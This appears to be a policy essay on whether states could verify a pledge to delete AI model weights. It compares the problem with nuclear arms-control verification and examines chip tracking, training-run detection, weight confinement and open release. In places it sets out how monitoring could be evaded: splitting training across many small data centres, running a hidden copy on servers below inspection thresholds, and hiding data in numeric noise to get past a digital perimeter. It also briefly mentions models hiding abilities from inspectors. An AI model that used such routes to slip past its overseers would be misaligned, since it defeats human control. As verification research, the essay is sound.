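Inspectors dug up bomb fragments and tested soil at places where Iraq said it had destroyed weapons. This could show that Iraq had destroyed some weapons there, but not how many it had started with. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that much of what Iraq had failed to prove was true. It found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and probably its remaining bulk biological agent soon afterwards.

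In the 1990s the IAEA told the Security Council that governments have to decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept. They accepted the uncertainty about South Africa, which had volunteered its records and had little reason to keep a bomb, but the United States and its allies did not accept it about Iraq, which had hidden weapons programs before. The state with the trillion-weight model would be in Iraq's position if it deleted every copy in good faith before inviting witnesses.

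*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a way to make a warhead's history easier to check. Whenever a state moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead, it would send its rival a hash of the details and a mathematical proof that those details complied with the treaty. Each record would include the previous record's hash, as in the tamper-evident logs for weights. The rival could later ask to see selected details. The system would combine an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither country had to trust the other's.

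The details would come from each state's own inventory database, so there would be no record to challenge for a warhead the state never entered. Perry argues that states have good reason to keep these databases accurate, since errors could lead to a lost weapon and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. These risks discourage falsification, but they don't prove that a database is complete.

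### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

| | Warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming what it is without revealing it | Needs special equipment and a genuine reference | A protected chip can compute the file's hash |
| Obtaining a genuine reference | Take a warhead from a deployed missile | Take the file from a server that is answering real users |
| Effect of destroying one | The state has one fewer until it builds another | None, if another copy exists |
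| What limits the number of hidden ones | The supply of uranium and plutonium | Disk space |
| Upkeep of a hidden one | Replacing parts that wear out, such as tritium and batteries | Occasionally refreshing a flash drive |

Weights are much easier to identify than warheads, because a hash can identify a file without revealing its contents. The verifier still needs to know that the first file hashed is the real model, but it can check this by testing how well the model answers questions. A comparable performance test of a warhead would be unsafe. Because protected chips are vulnerable to the attacks described earlier, they would need as much scrutiny as an information barrier.

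Destroying a warhead sets a state back more than deleting a copy of a model's weights does. Dismantlement separates the warhead's explosives from its nuclear material, which inspectors can then guard. To replace the warhead, the state has to find more plutonium or uranium, both of which are scarce and hard to make. But if a state destroys nine of ten copies of a model's weights while inspectors watch, it can restore all nine from the tenth in a few hours. Even a hidden warhead becomes less reliable, because half of its tritium decays roughly every 12 years.

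AI chips may be the closer parallel to nuclear material. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that inspectors could check a country's account of its advanced chips much as the IAEA checks accounts of uranium. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting them would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But the study is about rules for large training runs, so it offers no way to find a finished model on a drive.

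Baker also identifies weaknesses in this parallel. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what software a machine was running. The nuclear record is mixed. The strongest systems have had no known major failure, unlike the IAEA's early inspections of declared sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look.

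One objection to this contrast is that nuclear accounts were never exact either. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium and could not account for 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%. The gap came mostly from measurement errors, material stuck in equipment and poor early records, but it was equivalent to 350 bombs at the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one. If governments can negotiate with gaps of that size, it may seem unreasonable to demand certainty about weights.

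They could tolerate such gaps partly because both sides had thousands of warheads. In planning checks on stored plutonium, the Trilateral Initiative assumed that losing about 1% of the inventory could be strategically important. If 10 out of 1,000 containers were missing, checking about 260 at random would give a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Smaller losses could go unnoticed without changing the balance between the two countries much.

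That tolerance shrinks as the permitted number falls. Cliff and colleagues cite Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who argued in 1961 that even a few hidden weapons become important as arsenals approach zero. A pledge to delete a model sets the permitted number of copies at zero. Unlike a hidden warhead, a hidden copy of the weights can be duplicated, so a state that keeps one can run the model on as many chips as it has.

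## What can still be verified once the weights exist

Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a file, so they can check a promise not to train a model more easily than a promise to delete one. MIRI therefore argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments must halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model.

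### Why checking gets harder when training ends

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and several megawatts of power for weeks or months, at sites that other countries may be able to find. The resulting weights fit on a small drive, and running the model takes far less equipment than training it.

Suppose the trillion-weight model took 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in the American export rule. Finishing in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100 chips at the chip speed MIRI's draft agreement assumes. Those chips would draw roughly 16 megawatts. At 4 bits per weight, the weights file is 500 GB, and eight H100s can hold it in memory and run it. The training run therefore uses about 1,600 times as many chips as one running copy, and a copy that is stored but not running uses none.

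Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to show that a forbidden training run did not happen, partly by showing what the chips did instead:

1. Governments track specialized AI chips from the factory, so that an owner cannot secretly collect more than it declares.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
3. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
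4. Inspectors pick chips at random. For each snapshot, the owner has to produce a training record, and the two sides check that retraining from it would give the same weights.

A snapshot of a chip's memory that matches no permitted run is evidence of a violation. If an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspecting 100 random chips gives a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the 5,000. If the owner instead runs a forbidden model on eight chips, the chance is 0.8%. Weights on an unused drive never appear in a chip's memory, so snapshots cannot detect them.

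Shavit acknowledges that once a large model exists, its owner can copy the weights without detection and run them on consumer graphics chips. A trillion-weight model would need at least sixteen 32 GB gaming cards, which is inconvenient but possible. He thinks policing people's personal computers to prevent this would be unethical, so he focuses on how models are created.

### Training can be hidden too

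The argument is weaker if a state can train a model in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes splitting a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more, a state determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal the training run. In 2023, researchers counted about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

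For this reason the report recommends tracking chips, which few companies can make, rather than searching for buildings. According to the draft agreement, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. A good inventory might reveal that 13,000 chips are missing, but a shortfall of eight would look like a clerical error.

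Training limits also control only part of what a model can do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event. But he points out that a reasoning model can gain new abilities without more training if its owner uses more computation for each answer. A state with a hidden copy could therefore get more out of it than the model's original test scores suggest.

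### How much computing a hidden copy needs

A running model needs memory for its weights and for the text it is working on. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB after loading the 500 GB file. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token. At that rate, an agent (the model working through a task on its own) needs 7 GB to hold 100,000 tokens in memory, so one server could run about 20 agents at once. A server with eight 288 GB chips, the size used in NVIDIA's newest racks, could run about 250.

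The table extends this estimate to larger numbers of agents. It is based only on memory, so the true requirements could be several times higher or lower. The last column uses the draft agreement's rough judgments about how easily governments could find a data center of each size.

| Agents at once | H100s needed | 288 GB chips needed | Finding the H100s if they are all at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
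| 20 | 8 | 8 | Quite difficult |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 80 | Unclear |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 800 | Probably fairly easy |
| 250,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 | Easy |

A few thousand agents could therefore escape notice. The operation would probably become visible at around 25,000 agents on H100s. That threshold could be several times higher on the newer chips, although each of those chips also draws more power.

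Spreading the chips out would make them harder to find. Agents working on separate tasks don't have to exchange data, so a state could split 10,000 chips among 100 buildings. Training is harder to spread out because the chips constantly share their results. The draft agreement therefore suggests slow cables between groups of chips in declared data centers, which would allow them to serve users but not to train large models efficiently. This would not hinder a hidden copy, since its agents could run on separate groups of chips.

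The state would still need uncounted chips to run the model. If inspectors had accounted for all but 1,000 of its H100s, repeating the 10^26-operation training run on those 1,000 chips would take more than three years. But the same chips could immediately run 125 copies of the finished model, supporting 2,500 agents in total.

A state might not need to hide the chips that run a secret copy, because an eight-chip server is below the limit of 16 H100s that MIRI's draft sets for unmonitored groups of chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI chose the limit partly because smaller groups would be even harder to find. Running the copy on such a server would break the state's promise to delete the model, but not the rule on chips.

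If a model is used on a large enough scale, that use may be detectable from its results even when it can't be detected from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching economic statistics, scientific publications and private financial data for signs that a country is benefiting substantially from AI. This would not catch a model that a state uses only for a few secret projects. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. A threshold of 25,000 agents is far too high to address that concern.

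### Keeping the weights in a few monitored data centers

The main proposal for avoiding this problem is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites from the start. The developer trains the model at a site that outsiders already monitor, and every checkpoint stays there or moves only to another monitored site. Customers use the model only over a network.

Enforcing rules on a model's use requires knowing about every running copy and applying the rules to each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers confinement the most promising way to find out about every running copy, and says of strong security for weights that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference" (running trained models). It estimates that developing such confinement would take one to five years. MIRI's March 2026 summary still describes monitoring every copy as difficult but perhaps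 achievable if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centers.

Harack and colleagues call the same idea model location control. They would surround each site with an air gap or a *digital perimeter*, a boundary designed to let the verifier notice any data that crosses it. They consider this perimeter imperfect because a holder could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise. Limits on outgoing data and checks on the model's answers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

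The security also has to work against the state that hosts the site, so the rival needs to help design and run it. Even then, the host could expel the inspectors and seize the building. Cameras and seals would show that the host had broken the agreement but would not get the weights back. A site in a neutral country would make a seizure less likely, although the holder would then depend on that country for access to its own model.

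Concentrating the model has other drawbacks for its owner. Customers could not run it on their own hardware, and a failure at one site would affect a large share of them. Governments can also watch or strike concentrated chips more easily in a crisis, which the draft agreement describes as an advantage, though the country that owns the chips may disagree.

Some alternatives would allow the weights to be moved. One is hardware locks, which depend on chips that a state cannot break into. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more speculative one, in which a small part of the model, such as one layer, runs only in a monitored data center. Every use of the model would then have to pass through that center, even if the rest of the model was somewhere else. That layer would have to be very difficult to reproduce. If the trillion-weight model had 60 layers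 of equal size, one layer would have about 17 billion weights, and a state that recorded enough of its inputs and outputs might train a substitute.

Another option is to restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to approved models. According to the report, this might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 of the best chips. The trillion-weight model, however, needs eight or fewer. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that monitored chips could block unknown models, but note that this proves nothing about unmonitored chips.

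### What the proposed agreements leave out

Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers the development and mass use of leading models without intruding on smaller projects. They describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Even if all six worked as intended, a hidden copy of the weights on one server would be outside this scope. Whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence might still expose it, since these don't depend on the number of chips.

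Harack and colleagues also consider rules on how people use models. They expect that after about five years of serious effort, inspectors could verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute. Their plan requires control of the hardware. It may also require control of the weights, since a state could otherwise copy models freely and run them on chips the plan doesn't cover.

MIRI's draft agreement allows existing models to stay in use. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained above the draft's main threshold by mid-2025, many of them openly released. It judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much, which made it reasonable to focus on training rather than use. But models have improved considerably since, and MIRI warns in the draft that a model able to automate much of AI research could speed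 up the search for more efficient training methods. A state could then do more with the few chips it had hidden.

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out the tests that were hardest to verify. Early that year the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley recounts, they failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Countries could likewise limit new AI training without restricting existing weights. This would avoid a promise that nobody can check, but every existing model would remain available to its owner.

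### Whether a hidden copy loses its value

One reply is that hidden weights soon become obsolete, so verifiers need not worry much about them. In 2025 MIRI estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. While competition continues at that pace, a model hidden for two years may be worse than models anyone can buy.

This reply does not hold if the agreement stops AI progress. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the number used to train the trillion-weight model in this example, and restricts research into better methods. The halt could last decades. If countries also deleted their strongest existing models, a hidden copy could become the most capable model anywhere, and it would remain so for as long as everyone else complied.

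A halt therefore also gives states a stronger reason to cheat. With the earlier figures, a state benefited from hiding a copy only if the chance of exposure was below 20%. If the halt made the copy's value equal to the loss from exposure, that threshold would rise to 50%.

A hidden model is less useful than an AI program run openly. Its owner cannot sell access to it, running it at scale risks exposure, and its knowledge becomes outdated. The owner could update it with modest further training, since 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but building a much stronger successor would require a large training run that inspectors have a better chance of finding. Limits on training would therefore still have some value even if every state had secretly kept its best model, though they would not help against a model that was already dangerous on a few servers.

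### How the timing of a pledge changes what inspectors can check

| When the holder makes the pledge | What a verifier could still establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No large run takes place on the chips it has counted, or training starts only at a monitored site | Small runs, and runs on chips missing from the count |
| While every copy is still in monitored storage | Where the copies are, how the holder uses them, and whether destroying them leaves any | Anything that got past the checks at the exits |
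| After wide internal use without outside monitoring | The declared copies are gone, and the holder is not training a large successor on counted chips | Whether anyone kept a copy earlier |
| After public release | Large training runs on counted chips, including major changes to the released model, and what monitored data centers run | Who has copies, and whether any particular person has deleted theirs |

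Before training, the verifier can still prevent a violation. Harack and colleagues describe a system that locks the chips until inspectors have approved a training plan. They also consider checking only after training, which gives inspectors more complete records and lets the holder keep its work secret for longer. But a state could then finish a forbidden model before anyone noticed. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

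While the weights stay in monitored storage, a pledge to delete them is still credible because the verifier has watched every copy since the first checkpoint. This is no longer true once the holder moves the weights to ordinary servers for its staff. Suppose 200 people and automated systems can then reach the file, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of making an unrecorded copy. After one year, there is an 18% chance that at least one unrecorded copy exists, and returning the declared copies to the monitored site doesn't reduce that chance.

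The state with the trillion-weight model is already at the third stage. Its rival could ask it to destroy the ten declared copies, but would learn more from monitoring its chips. If the rival could account for more of those chips, the state could run fewer hidden agents and would be less able to train a successor. A promise to keep future models in monitored data centers would also be easier to check than a promise about the existing model.

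### After public release

Once a developer publishes its weights, the custody and non-transfer claims are permanently false, and a deletion claim would require everyone who downloaded the weights to erase them. If 10,000 people have copies and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Nobody has a complete list of everyone who downloaded the weights, and some of those people may have passed them on.

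The developer can remove its download page and stop offering updates, and governments can order hosting companies to take the file down. These measures make new copies harder to get but do not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Changes to a released model can be partly controlled. The draft agreement describes preventing large modifications as feasible, since these need many chips. Harack and colleagues call further training almost impossible to govern fully once weights have spread, because small changes take little computing power. Both claims can be true, but a small change may be enough to remove a model's safety training.

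Developers might one day release models that resist further training. Harack and colleagues cite early experiments that had some success, but they do not know whether the protection can withstand a highly capable adversary. The protection could also prevent inspectors from retraining a suspicious model to reveal abilities it is hiding. Developers would have to add it before release, because they cannot add it to copies that other people already have.
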